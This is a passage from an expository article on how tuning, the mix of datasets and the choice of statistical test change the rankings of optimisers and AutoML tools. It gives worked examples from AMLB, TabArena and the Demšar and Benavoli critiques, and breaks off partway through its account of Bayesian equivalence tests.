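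Retuning mostly shrank the gaps in this case. Muon and Soap, which treat each matrix of weights as a whole, stayed ahead of AdamW at every size tested. The order among the newer optimisers changed more easily. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, another optimiser. Using the same settings for all of them would also be unfair, because the best weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

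Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked them the other way around. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches. Tuning may also have contributed. For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues reused learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better.

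The ranking at larger scales is less clear. Wen and colleagues project that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Khona and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found Muon and Soap consistently ahead on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. They transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of the updates, so tuning AdamW separately might narrow the gap. Still, they measured performance directly at a scale that Wen and colleagues only extrapolated to.

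Giving every optimiser the same number of trials doesn't make the tuning equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings each for Muon and AdamW on four small language and vision tasks. They then calculated how far short of the best setting a researcher would typically fall by trying only some of the 23.

| Settings tried | Average shortfall, AdamW | Average shortfall, Muon |
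|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With the best settings and equal training data, Muon's loss averaged over training was 3 to 4% lower than AdamW's on the language tasks and 17 to 22% lower on the vision tasks. Muon's extra shortfall of about 6 points with one random setting could eliminate its lead on language. With five settings, the extra shortfall is only 1.3 points, and Muon would probably keep its lead. These figures depend on which 23 settings were in each pool, and Akhtar and colleagues note that equal numbers of settings don't cover the two search spaces equally well.

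Muon also has a second learning rate, for the weights it leaves to AdamW, which could give it an unfair advantage if researchers tuned it more carefully than the learning rate of the AdamW baseline. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) checks this on models with 60 million parameters. Reusing AdamW's tuned learning rate for those weights left Muon within 0.016 of its best loss, a smaller difference than its lead over AdamW, which was between 0.03 and 0.20.

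## How the mix of datasets changes the ranking

A benchmark averages results over different kinds of datasets, and the experimenter's choice of datasets sets how much weight each kind gets. If one tool is better on small tables and another on large ones, the share of small tables can determine which tool ranks first.

### How the mix decides an average

Suppose tool A beats tool B on 60% of small datasets and 35% of large ones, with no ties. If a share $s$ of the benchmark is small, A's overall win rate is

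$$0.60\,s + 0.35\,(1-s) = 0.35 + 0.25\,s$$

A wins a majority when this exceeds 0.50, which requires $s > 0.60$.

| Share of small datasets | A's overall win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.0% | B |
| 50% | 47.5% | B |
| 60% | 50.0% | tie |
| 90% | 57.5% | A |

Adding more datasets in the same proportions makes the win rate more precise but doesn't change which tool leads. A different mix can reverse the result only if the tools lead in different subgroups. If tool A won 60% of small datasets and 52% of large ones, it would be ahead in every mix.

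AMLB's published scores for GAMA and H2O AutoML give a real example. The table below covers the 41 two-class tasks with a four-hour budget, and counts the tasks on which each tool had the higher average AUC to three decimals. Scores for failed folds were filled in by AMLB's rule. Small datasets are those with up to 8,237 rows.

| | GAMA ahead | Tied | H2O AutoML ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 small datasets | 14 | 3 | 5 |
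| 19 large datasets | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| All 41 datasets | 14 | 7 | 20 |

H2O AutoML wins overall, but 54% of these tasks are small. If the win rates in each group stayed the same, GAMA would lead in any benchmark where more than about 66% of the tasks are small. GAMA's lead on small datasets is less certain than its deficit on large ones, because its 14–5 record there has a p-value of 0.06. Three of H2O AutoML's 15 wins on large datasets are due to failed runs. The versions also differ in age, since GAMA's four-hour results date from 2021 and H2O AutoML's from 2023.

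### How a Bradley-Terry tree finds subgroups

The 8,237-row cut-off comes from a Bradley-Terry tree, which Gijsbers and colleagues used to search for groups of datasets with different rankings. The method starts by ordering the tools on each fold of each dataset and converting that order into pairwise wins. It then gives every tool a positive number $w_i$, called its worth, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

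The worths add up to 1. If three tools have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best beats the second with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and the weakest with a probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The fitting procedure finds the worths that make the observed wins most likely.

The algorithm then tests whether the same worths fit all the datasets. It sorts the comparisons by a dataset property, such as the number of rows, and examines the model's errors along the sorted list. If the property doesn't matter, errors in both directions are spread evenly along the list. If a tool wins more often than predicted on small tables and less often on large ones, its worth is unstable.

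If any property shows significant instability, the algorithm splits the data on the property with the lowest p-value, at the value that most improves the fit. It then fits new worths on each side and repeats the test. It stops when it finds no further significant instability, when the tree reaches a set depth, or when another split would leave too few observations in a group. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

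With the opening example, suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons on small tables and 35 of 100 on large ones. For two tools, A's fitted worth $w$ is simply its win rate. The log-likelihood of $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons is

$$k \ln w + (n-k)\ln(1-w)$$

A single worth of 0.475 for all 200 comparisons gives a log-likelihood of −138.4. Separate worths of 0.60 and 0.35 for the two groups give log-likelihoods of −67.3 and −64.7, which add up to −132.0. The improvement of 6.3 has a p-value of about 0.0004 under an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which is simpler than the test used in the tree.

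That p-value assumes 200 independent comparisons. AMLB's tree counts every fold as an observation, although the ten folds of a dataset have the same size and often the same winner. If the 200 comparisons were ten folds from each of 20 datasets, and the folds of a dataset always agreed, they would provide only 20 independent comparisons. The improvement would shrink to 0.63 and the p-value would rise to 0.26. AMLB's splits are therefore probably less certain than the tests suggest.

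### Subgroups in AMLB

For the one-hour classification results, Gijsbers and colleagues let the tree split only on the number of rows and columns, to keep it easy to read.

| Rows | Columns | Tasks | Leader | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8,237 | up to 1,301 | 32 | AutoGluon, best quality, narrowly | AutoGluon, high quality; auto-sklearn 2 |
| up to 8,237 | over 1,301 | 5 | AutoGluon, best quality | AutoGluon, high quality; LightAutoML |
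| over 8,237 | up to 43 | 17 | AutoGluon, best quality, by a large margin | AutoGluon, high quality; then FLAML |
| over 8,237 | over 43 | 17 | AutoGluon, best quality, by a large margin | AutoGluon, high quality; then AutoGluon, limited prediction time |

AutoGluon's best-quality preset ranks first in every leaf, or group of datasets, so a different share of large or wide tables would change its margin but probably not its first place. The mix matters more for the lower-ranked tools. Auto-sklearn 2's strong result on small tables is doubtful because its developers built its starting portfolio with information from many of the datasets in AMLB. Gijsbers and colleagues left the tool out of their main rankings for this reason.

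The cut-offs are less exact than they look. The dataset fabert has 8,237 rows and the next larger one has 9,873, so any cut-off between those sizes would produce the same groups.

The leaf for small, wide tables has only five tasks, and one of them, arcene, has 100 rows. Four are two-class problems, and on three of those another entry had a higher average AUC than AutoGluon's best-quality preset. H2O AutoML led on Bioresponse, LightAutoML on christine, and a tuned random forest on Internet-Advertisements, each by 0.005 or less. Replacing one or two datasets could easily change the order in this leaf.

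Gijsbers and colleagues also built separate trees for each type of task and found an exception to AutoGluon's lead. Several other tools did better on small two-class problems with balanced classes. Six of AMLB's tasks clearly fit this description, with up to 8,237 rows and classes of nearly equal size.

| Dataset | AutoGluon, best quality (AUC) | Best rival tool (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| christine | 0.826 | LightAutoML, 0.831 |
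| gina | 0.991 | FLAML, 0.992 |
| jasmine | 0.886 | GAMA, 0.891 |
| madeline | 0.945 | auto-sklearn, 0.965 |
| philippine | 0.878 | auto-sklearn, 0.915 |
| sylvine | 0.990 | MLJAR and TPOT, 0.992 |

In a benchmark of only these six datasets, AutoGluon would trail a rival on every one, though four of the gaps are tiny. All except gina come from the same round of an AutoML competition. AutoGluon's weaker results here may therefore have more to do with how the competition's organisers prepared their data than with size or class balance.

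### Subgroups in AutoMLBench

Eldeeb and colleagues compared average scores at 240 minutes across subgroups of datasets. The tools' improvement over the random forest baseline was smaller on problems with more than two classes than overall. The tools also struggled on tables with many columns and few rows. Eldeeb and colleagues call ATM "a clear winner" on tables with many rows and few columns.

This last finding is surprising because ATM searches only three simple classifiers by default. Two of them, decision trees and logistic regression, usually train quickly, so ATM may complete more trials on a large table than tools that try slower models. Failed runs may also have helped ATM. At 240 minutes it completed about 86 of the 100 datasets, while auto-sklearn completed 99, so if the subgroup averages leave out failures, ATM's average could cover fewer of the difficult tables.

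Eldeeb and colleagues don't define "many" or "few", and they report neither the number of datasets in each subgroup nor any significance tests. AutoMLBench has only eight datasets with more than 100,000 rows, and some of those overlap. CovPokElec has 1,455,525 rows, exactly as many as covertype (581,012), a poker-hand dataset (829,201) and an electricity dataset (45,312) combined. The poker and electricity datasets are also in AutoMLBench separately, so a tool that does well on the poker data probably gets credit for it twice. AirlinesCodrnaAdult likewise combines two of the benchmark's other datasets with a third.

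The results for wide, short tables have a different weakness, which is that the test sets are small. Two versions of auto-sklearn differed by 6% to 13% across repeated runs on a dataset with 64 rows and more than 4,700 columns. Both had chosen the same model and hyperparameters, and only the data preparation was different. But the test set had only about 19 rows, so a gap of that size is a difference of one to three predictions.

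### The risk of searching for subgroups

An analyst who tests enough dataset properties will find some that seem to matter by chance. With 42 unrelated properties and a significance threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{42} = 0.88$$

Eldeeb and colleagues trained a small decision tree on their 100 datasets to predict when auto-sklearn's warm start would help, using 42 dataset properties, including the number of rows, class balance and correlations between columns. They report an F1 of 0.85 but don't mention checking the tree on held-out datasets.

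Some of the tree's rules look like over-fitting. One recommends the warm start when the rarest class makes up more than half of the rows, which is impossible. For less noisy data, the rules recommend it only when the rarest class makes up between 10% and 27% of the rows, for no obvious reason. A similar tree for auto-sklearn's ensemble reached an F1 of 0.70. For SmartML's ensemble, Eldeeb and colleagues tried several models and found no relationship with the dataset properties.

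Small subgroups also make tools appear to have different strengths when they don't. *Automated Machine Learning in Action* (Leyh, 2026) compared Auto-Keras, auto-sklearn, H2O AutoML and TPOT on 22 datasets, divided into twelve overlapping segments by properties such as size and share of categorical columns. H2O AutoML did well across varied datasets, especially on two-class problems. Auto-sklearn did well on problems with more than two classes, particularly when there were many columns. No tool was best in every segment.

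That last result would be likely even if one tool had the same advantage on every dataset. Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of beating its only rival on each dataset, and a segment contains 11 of the 22 datasets. The tool then has a 75% chance of winning on most of the segment's datasets. If the twelve segments were independent, it would have only a 3% chance of winning all of them. The segments share datasets, so the actual chance is higher, but more rivals would lower it.

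Leyh stated the hypotheses about H2O AutoML and auto-sklearn in advance, based on earlier studies, which is better than looking for patterns afterwards. However, the datasets came from earlier benchmarks, including some that had suggested the hypotheses, so new datasets would provide a stronger test.

### How benchmarks choose their datasets

In most AutoML papers, researchers test their tools on datasets they picked themselves. Gijsbers and colleagues cite three papers published at about the same time, each with a different set. This makes it hard to compare results between papers and leaves room for cherry-picking.

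The choice of benchmark can change results in numerical optimisation, a neighbouring field where algorithms search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In *SELECTOR*, Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022) compared the same three algorithms on five standard sets of test functions. The same statistical analysis gave conflicting results on different sets, so a researcher could pick the set that favoured a particular algorithm. Some of these results may disagree about whether a difference was statistically significant rather than which algorithm was ahead, since one set had 15 functions and another had 120.

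Cenikj and colleagues then built more varied test sets from all 222 functions. They described each function with 63 numbers and treated two functions as similar if their descriptions were close enough. They tried three ways of choosing:

- grouping similar functions and drawing the same number from each group
- choosing functions so that each one left out was similar to at least one chosen
- choosing functions so that no two were similar to each other

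After each method was repeated 30 times, the statistical conclusions became consistent. They can still be wrong for a particular user, because they depend on giving every kind of problem equal weight. A bank whose tables are nearly all alike would want a different mix.

AMLB instead uses written criteria, which require datasets to be freely available, represent realistic problems and come from varied fields. Gijsbers and colleagues removed near-duplicates, such as the same table with its categories encoded differently, and avoided including all six similar software-quality datasets from an earlier collection. They also dropped datasets that almost any algorithm can solve, because the tools perform about equally well on them. Dropping these datasets makes the ranking clearer, but it probably also makes the choice of tool look more important than it is for a typical user, whose data may be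 easy.

Even after duplicates are removed, a tool can benefit from its developers having already used the benchmark's datasets. Auto-sklearn's warm start draws on 208 public datasets. AMLB blocked it from using any of the 39 datasets in the benchmark's 2019 version, but the block matches datasets by name, so it can miss a copy under a different name. Even a tool without a warm start can benefit if its developers repeatedly test it on public datasets and keep the changes that raise its score.

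*TabPack* (2026) introduces a method for building ensembles of neural networks. For its comparison on TabArena, the paper uses a variant of the method's scoring rule because it did better on TabArena's classification tasks. This choice, which the paper discloses, may make the method's score slightly higher than it would be on new datasets.

Secret datasets would prevent this kind of tuning, but outside researchers couldn't reproduce the results. A series of AutoML competitions used a compromise. Entrants developed their tools using a public leaderboard, and the organisers then ran the final versions on different datasets, some of them new and others public but disguised.

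Zöller and Huber found that tools ranked very differently in Kaggle competitions than on benchmark datasets. The competitions use a different mix of datasets, but part of the difference could also come from tuning on familiar benchmark data. Gijsbers and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons with Kaggle's human entrants, since many entries are test runs and most of the results are several years old.

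### TabArena's 51 datasets

TabArena is the most thorough attempt so far to choose datasets by hand. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, images converted to tables, datasets with quality or licence problems, and tables that nobody had published for a real prediction task. Only 15 of AMLB's 104 tasks met their criteria. The earlier benchmark with the most qualifying datasets had 39, out of 300.

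TabArena also excludes some datasets because of their size, not because they are flawed. Its first version focuses on small and medium-sized data, so it leaves out tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. Some earlier benchmarks used datasets with the same name but different columns or even different targets, so comparing the benchmarks' results on a single dataset was often invalid.

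TabArena's datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows, with a median of 6,497, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They include 30 two-class problems, 8 with more than two classes and 13 regression tasks. Replacing a few of the eight datasets with more than two classes can easily change the ranking for that type of problem.

TabArena counts 36 of its 51 datasets (71%) as small, meaning they have up to 10,000 training rows. In AMLB, 37 of the 71 classification tasks (52%) have up to 8,237 rows. If the tools from the opening example behaved the same way on both benchmarks, tool A would win 53% of TabArena's datasets but 48% of AMLB's. TabArena's share of small datasets is also above the 66% at which GAMA would overtake H2O AutoML.

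The number of repeated splits can change the weights again. TabArena uses 30 splits for each dataset with fewer than 2,500 rows and 9 for every other dataset, because results on small datasets are noisier. The 36 small datasets account for 681 of the 816 splits. Averaging over splits instead of datasets would raise the weight of small datasets from 71% to 83%, and A's win rate from 53% to 56%.

### Which models lead on which datasets

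In TabArena's first results, from 2025, the ranking depended heavily on dataset size. Foundation models did best on small tables, even without tuning. One of these models, TabPFNv2, accepted at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, so a benchmark of larger tables would have excluded it.

The ranking of gradient-boosted trees and neural networks depended more on how much tuning each got than on the mix of datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that with tuning and ensembling, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees.

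In TabArena, pipelines that combine several kinds of models did best overall. AutoGluon is one of these, so its strength in AMLB carried over to a benchmark that shares few of AMLB's datasets. This is good evidence that its ranking is stable, although TabArena's first author, Nick Erickson, also develops AutoGluon.

By September 2026, the leading foundation model's position no longer depended on TabArena's small datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* reports separate rankings for all 51 datasets, the 36 small ones, the 15 larger ones, the classification datasets and the regression datasets. The TabPFN-3.5-Thinking variant has the highest Elo rating in all five. The standard version is second in four, but TabFM+ ranks above it on the small datasets. These are again the developers' own figures, and the groups overlap, so the five results aren't independent.

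Even when the average is stable, the best tool can differ from one dataset to another. *FTFM* (2026) lists the errors of five foundation models on each of TabArena's 38 classification datasets. On each of the first five datasets listed, either TabFM or EXAONE-Tabular, another foundation model, has the lowest error.

| Dataset | TabFM (error) | EXAONE-Tabular (error) |
|---|---|---|
| APSFailure | **0.0054** | 0.0061 |
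| Amazon_employee_access | 0.1420 | **0.1285** |
| Bank_Customer_Churn | **0.1233** | 0.1253 |
| Bioresponse | **0.1136** | 0.1185 |
| Diabetes130US | 0.3299 | **0.3186** |

TabFM wins on three of these five datasets and EXAONE-Tabular wins on two. EXAONE-Tabular would still win a majority in three of the ten ways to choose three datasets from the five. A larger pool would allow even more choices, so resampling the datasets is a useful check on any ranking.

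Neither AMLB nor TabArena measures how well a tool predicts the future, because both exclude data with a time order and split their tables at random. A shop that trains a model on last year's customers and uses it on next year's faces a harder problem, since customers' behaviour may change. BeyondArena, the benchmark on which ordinary neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 in some settings, includes tests on later data and is nearly three times as large as TabArena. The October 2026 version of its leaderboard, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, covers 142 datasets and 41 methods.

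TabArena's ranking is also weak evidence of how tools compare on tables much larger than its maximum of 150,000 rows. *TabPack* notes that its method may be at a disadvantage on TabArena because the validation sets there are smaller than in the paper's own benchmark. It adds that foundation models are known to do well on benchmarks like TabArena.

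## Statistical tests for comparing tools across datasets

Even on a benchmark with a sensible mix of datasets, a tool can lead by luck, because another sample of similar datasets might have favoured its rival. A significance test assumes that the tools are equally good (the null hypothesis) and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed (the p-value). The choice of test is also an evaluation setting, because the same scores can show a significant difference under one test but not another.

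The sample size in these tests is the number of datasets. Demšar explains that repeated splits make a dataset's score more reliable but don't add independent comparisons. The same is true of the folds in AMLB's Bradley-Terry trees.

### Comparing two tools

The sign test uses only wins and losses. If two tools are equally good, each should win about half the datasets, as in a series of coin tosses. When the tool that is behind wins $L$ of $N$ datasets, the p-value is

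$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{L}\binom{N}{i}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

The factor of 2 allows for a lead by either tool. With many datasets, a tool needs roughly $N/2 + 0.98\sqrt{N}$ wins for a p-value of 0.05, or about 60 wins on 100 datasets. Demšar splits ties evenly between the tools, because a tie supports the assumption that they perform equally well.

Some researchers count a win only if the difference is statistically significant on that dataset. Demšar objects that if one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, the wins would be unlikely to be due to chance, even if none were significant on its own.

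The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes account of how large the differences are. The experimenter subtracts one tool's score from the other's on every dataset, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. Here is a made-up comparison of tools A and B on eight datasets:

| Dataset | B minus A | Rank by size | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
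| 1 | +0.031 | 7 | B |
| 2 | −0.002 | 1 | A |
| 3 | +0.012 | 4 | B |
| 4 | +0.045 | 8 | B |
| 5 | −0.004 | 2 | A |
| 6 | +0.008 | 3 | B |
| 7 | +0.020 | 6 | B |
| 8 | +0.015 | 5 | B |

B's ranks add up to 33 and A's to 3. The test statistic $T$ is the smaller sum, 3. If the tools were equal, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, so all $2^8 = 256$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. A's sum is 3 or less in five of them and B's sum is 3 or less in another five, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The sign test on the same results, six wins to two, gives a p-value of 0.29.

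With more datasets, a normal approximation replaces the counting:

$$z = \frac{T - N(N+1)/4}{\sqrt{N(N+1)(2N+1)/24}}$$

A $z$ value below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. In the example, $z$ is −2.10 and the p-value is 0.036, close to the exact p-value.

If A had won on dataset 5 by 0.060 instead of 0.004, that difference would have the top rank. $T$ would rise to 9 and the p-value to 0.25. A win by 0.600 would give the same p-value, although A would then have the higher mean score. The Wilcoxon test therefore limits the influence of a single extreme result, but it can't show how extreme that result was. Unlike the sign test, it also assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

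### Comparing many tools at once

For three or more tools, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which uses the mean rank $R_j$ of each of the $k$ tools over $N$ datasets. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

It is zero when all the mean ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. Because this version misses too many real differences, Demšar converts it into

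$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi^2_F}{N(k-1) - \chi^2_F}$$

and compares that with a table of critical values.

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses fixed settings (mean rank 3.143), one tunes the minimum number of rows in a leaf (2.000), one tunes a confidence setting (2.893), and one tunes both (1.964). The Friedman test gives $\chi^2_F = 9.28$ and $F_F = 3.69$. The critical value for $F_F$ is 2.85, so at least one version differs from another, but the test can't identify which.

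The Nemenyi test then compares all the pairs. Two tools differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q_\alpha$ depends on the number of tools. For the four versions of C4.5 it is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst versions differ by only 1.179, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the Friedman test was significant.

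For ten tools, Demšar's table gives $q_{0.05} = 3.164$. With 104 datasets,

$$CD = 3.164\sqrt{\frac{10 \times 11}{6 \times 104}} = 3.164 \times 0.420 = 1.33$$

On the same 104 datasets, the critical difference is only 0.60 for five tools and 0.19 for two. Halving the critical difference for ten tools would take four times as many datasets.

In the 60-minute ranking by Campero Jurado and colleagues, the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any two of the five tools ranked from LightAutoML to auto-sklearn. AutoGluon's best-quality preset was 3.16 ranks ahead of LightAutoML. That gap is well beyond the critical difference, which is somewhat above 1.33 because the ranking includes simple baselines.

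A critical difference diagram displays such results by marking each tool's mean rank on an axis, usually with the best on the right, and using thick bars to join groups of tools that don't differ significantly. The bars can overlap. For example, at a looser threshold of 0.10, untuned C4.5 is significantly worse than both versions with a tuned leaf size, but the version that tunes only the confidence setting doesn't differ significantly from any of the others. Demšar warns against concluding that this version belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to place it.

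### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten tools make 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 0.05 level risks false findings, just as testing many dataset properties does. The formula in Carrasco, García and colleagues (2020), *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests*, gives a 90% probability of at least one false finding in 45 independent tests of equally good tools.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, so each of the 45 pairs needs a p-value below 0.0011 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the probability of any false finding at 5% or less. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

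In the C4.5 example, the same scores give no significant improvement with Nemenyi, one with Bonferroni and two with Holm. The Bonferroni and Holm results assume that the researcher decided beforehand to test only whether tuning improves on untuned C4.5, which takes three comparisons instead of six. The p-values are 0.016 for tuning both settings, 0.019 for tuning the leaf size and 0.607 for tuning the confidence setting. Under Bonferroni, every threshold is 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Under Holm, the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two are significant.

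### How other tools change the verdict on a pair

The Nemenyi test is one of several tests based on mean ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that its result for tools A and B depends on which other tools are in the comparison. Statisticians had raised this problem as early as 1966, but most textbooks ignored it.

Their first example has five algorithms with these accuracies on 20 datasets:

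| | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

Algorithms A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten of 20 datasets. If only these two are compared, the sign test, the Wilcoxon test and the mean-rank test all give a p-value of 1, so there is no evidence of a difference. When the other three algorithms are included, B's mean rank is 1.5 better than A's. This exceeds the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of $2.807\sqrt{5 \times 6/(6 \times 20)} = 1.40$, so the difference between A and B is now significant under the mean-rank test.

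This happens because the other three algorithms all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets, which puts B four places ahead. On the last ten, none of them ranks between A and B, so A is only one place ahead.

A researcher could produce this effect without intending to. Suppose a new tool and an existing one each win 10 of 20 datasets, and the researcher also enters three weaker versions of the new tool. If those versions always finish just behind the new tool, it ranks four places ahead of the existing tool when it wins and one place behind when it loses. Its mean rank is then 1.5 better, which is a significant difference even though the two tools won equally often.

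The ranking by Campero Jurado and colleagues includes three related AutoGluon presets as separate entries. The best of them is 3.16 ranks apart from LightAutoML, but up to 2 of those ranks could come from the other two presets finishing between them. Comparing the two tools directly would remove this uncertainty.

Including other tools in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two tools. In a second example, Benavoli and colleagues draw A's scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and B's from one with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so B wins on about 86% of datasets. With 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference in 94% of simulated benchmarks (a power of 0.94). If the comparison also includes three much better algorithms, with means of 5, 6 and 7, the mean-rank test detects it in only 4.6%.

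The added algorithms almost always finish ahead of both A and B, so they hardly affect the gap in mean rank between the two. But they raise the threshold for a significant gap from $1.96\sqrt{1/20} = 0.44$ to $1.96\sqrt{5/20} = 0.98$, so B must beat A on all 20 datasets instead of at least 15. With a 0.86 chance of winning on each dataset, B wins on all 20 with probability $0.86^{20}$, or about 0.05.

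Real classifiers show the same dependence, though less often. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a refinement of it called hidden naive Bayes. The difference between these two was significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four that included both, and in nine of the ten possible pools of five. The other classifiers in the pool affected whether the difference was significant for 4 of the 21 possible pairs.

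The mean-rank test can also find differences that don't exist too often. If several algorithms perform equally well and one performs differently, the chance of falsely finding a difference among the equal ones can exceed the intended 5%.

### Pairwise tests and their remaining weakness

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of tools with the Wilcoxon or sign test, which use only those two tools' scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are in the pool. The difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction in every pool they tried. The corrected threshold would drop below 0.0002 only with a pool of about 23 classifiers, which has 253 pairs.

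This solves only part of the problem, because the corrected threshold still depends on the pool. Under Holm's method, a pair's threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of pairs with p-values at least as large as its own. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the effect in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, using classifiers for time series such as heartbeat recordings.

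Published p-values for five classifiers on 108 datasets are enough for a worked example. The four pairs that include ResNet, the weakest of the five, all have p-values of 0.0001 or less. The table lists the other six pairs and their thresholds with and without the classifier ROCKET.

| Pair | p-value | Threshold, all five | Threshold, without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET, InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
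| MultiROCKET, ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | – |
| MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | 0.0489 | 0.0167 | 0.0500 |
| ROCKET, InceptionTime | 0.1549 | 0.0250 | – |
| ROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | 0.0500 | – |

H-InceptionTime doesn't differ significantly from MultiROCKET or InceptionTime when all five classifiers are compared. If ROCKET is left out, H-InceptionTime differs significantly from both, even though the other four classifiers' scores are the same.

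Adding a tool either tightens Holm's significance threshold for an existing pair or leaves it unchanged. A researcher who wants to call a new tool "not significantly worse" than the leader can therefore add more tools, but one who wants a significant result would have to remove or swap them.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also measured how often the pool of compared classifiers affects which differences are significant. They took four strong classifiers and added every possible set of four from another 19. The 3,876 sets produced four patterns of significant differences among the original four classifiers. The most common pattern came from 1,876 sets, fewer than half, and the others came from 1,197, 680 and 123.

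The order in the diagram can also change, because it still follows mean rank. Replacing ResNet with another classifier, STSF, moved DrCIF from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it and made the difference between the two significant.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would rather drop corrections for multiple comparisons. They argue that the same results for a pair of tools shouldn't be significant in one study but not in another just because the second study included more tools. A consistent correction would also have to count every variant that the developers tried and discarded, which is rarely practical. However, dropping corrections leads to more false findings. If ten tools were equally good, two or three of the 45 pairs would have a p-value below 0.05 on average. Publishing the uncorrected p-values at least lets readers apply their own correction.

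One alternative to the critical difference diagram is a comparison matrix with a cell for each pair of classifiers. The cell for MultiROCKET and ROCKET contains a mean difference in accuracy of 0.0119, a record of 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0023. Adding or removing other classifiers doesn't change these numbers, or the mean accuracies that the matrix uses to order the classifiers.

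That ordering is sensitive to extreme datasets and to differences in units, as mean scores usually are. Demšar had rejected averages across datasets for these reasons.

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, keep the ranks but weight them by the size of the gaps. On each dataset, they multiply a method's rank by

$$w = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}{\text{method's score} - \text{worst score}}$$

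In one of the paper's made-up scenarios, method A beats method B by 0.95 to 0.50 on 20 datasets and loses by 0.94 to 0.95 on another 20. A third method, C, scores 0.30 on all 40. A and B have the same mean rank, 1.5. After weighting, A scores 1.52 and B scores 3.75, where lower is better, because A's large wins count for more.

However, the weights make the score depend on the pool again. If C scored 0.49 instead of 0.30 on the first 20 datasets, B's weighted score would rise from 3.75 to 46.5, even though A and B performed as before.

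### Testing for practical equivalence

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it. If tool A beats tool B by 0.0001 on every one of 20 datasets, the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.000002, but few users would care which tool they used. A large p-value does not show that two tools are equally good, because the benchmark may have too few datasets to detect a difference.

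*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) proposes Bayesian tests that address both problems. Demšar, whose 2006 recommendations had made the older tests standard, is a co-author. The analyst first chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point of accuracy either way. The test then estimates the probability that the two tools are practically equivalent, and the probability that each is better than the other by more than that margin.

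The simplest version is a Bayesian sign test. It counts the datasets in each category and describes the uncertainty about their true shares $\theta$ with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1:

$$(\theta_A, \theta_{\text{equal}}, \theta_B) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(n_A,\ n_{\text{equal}} + 0.5,\ n_B)$$

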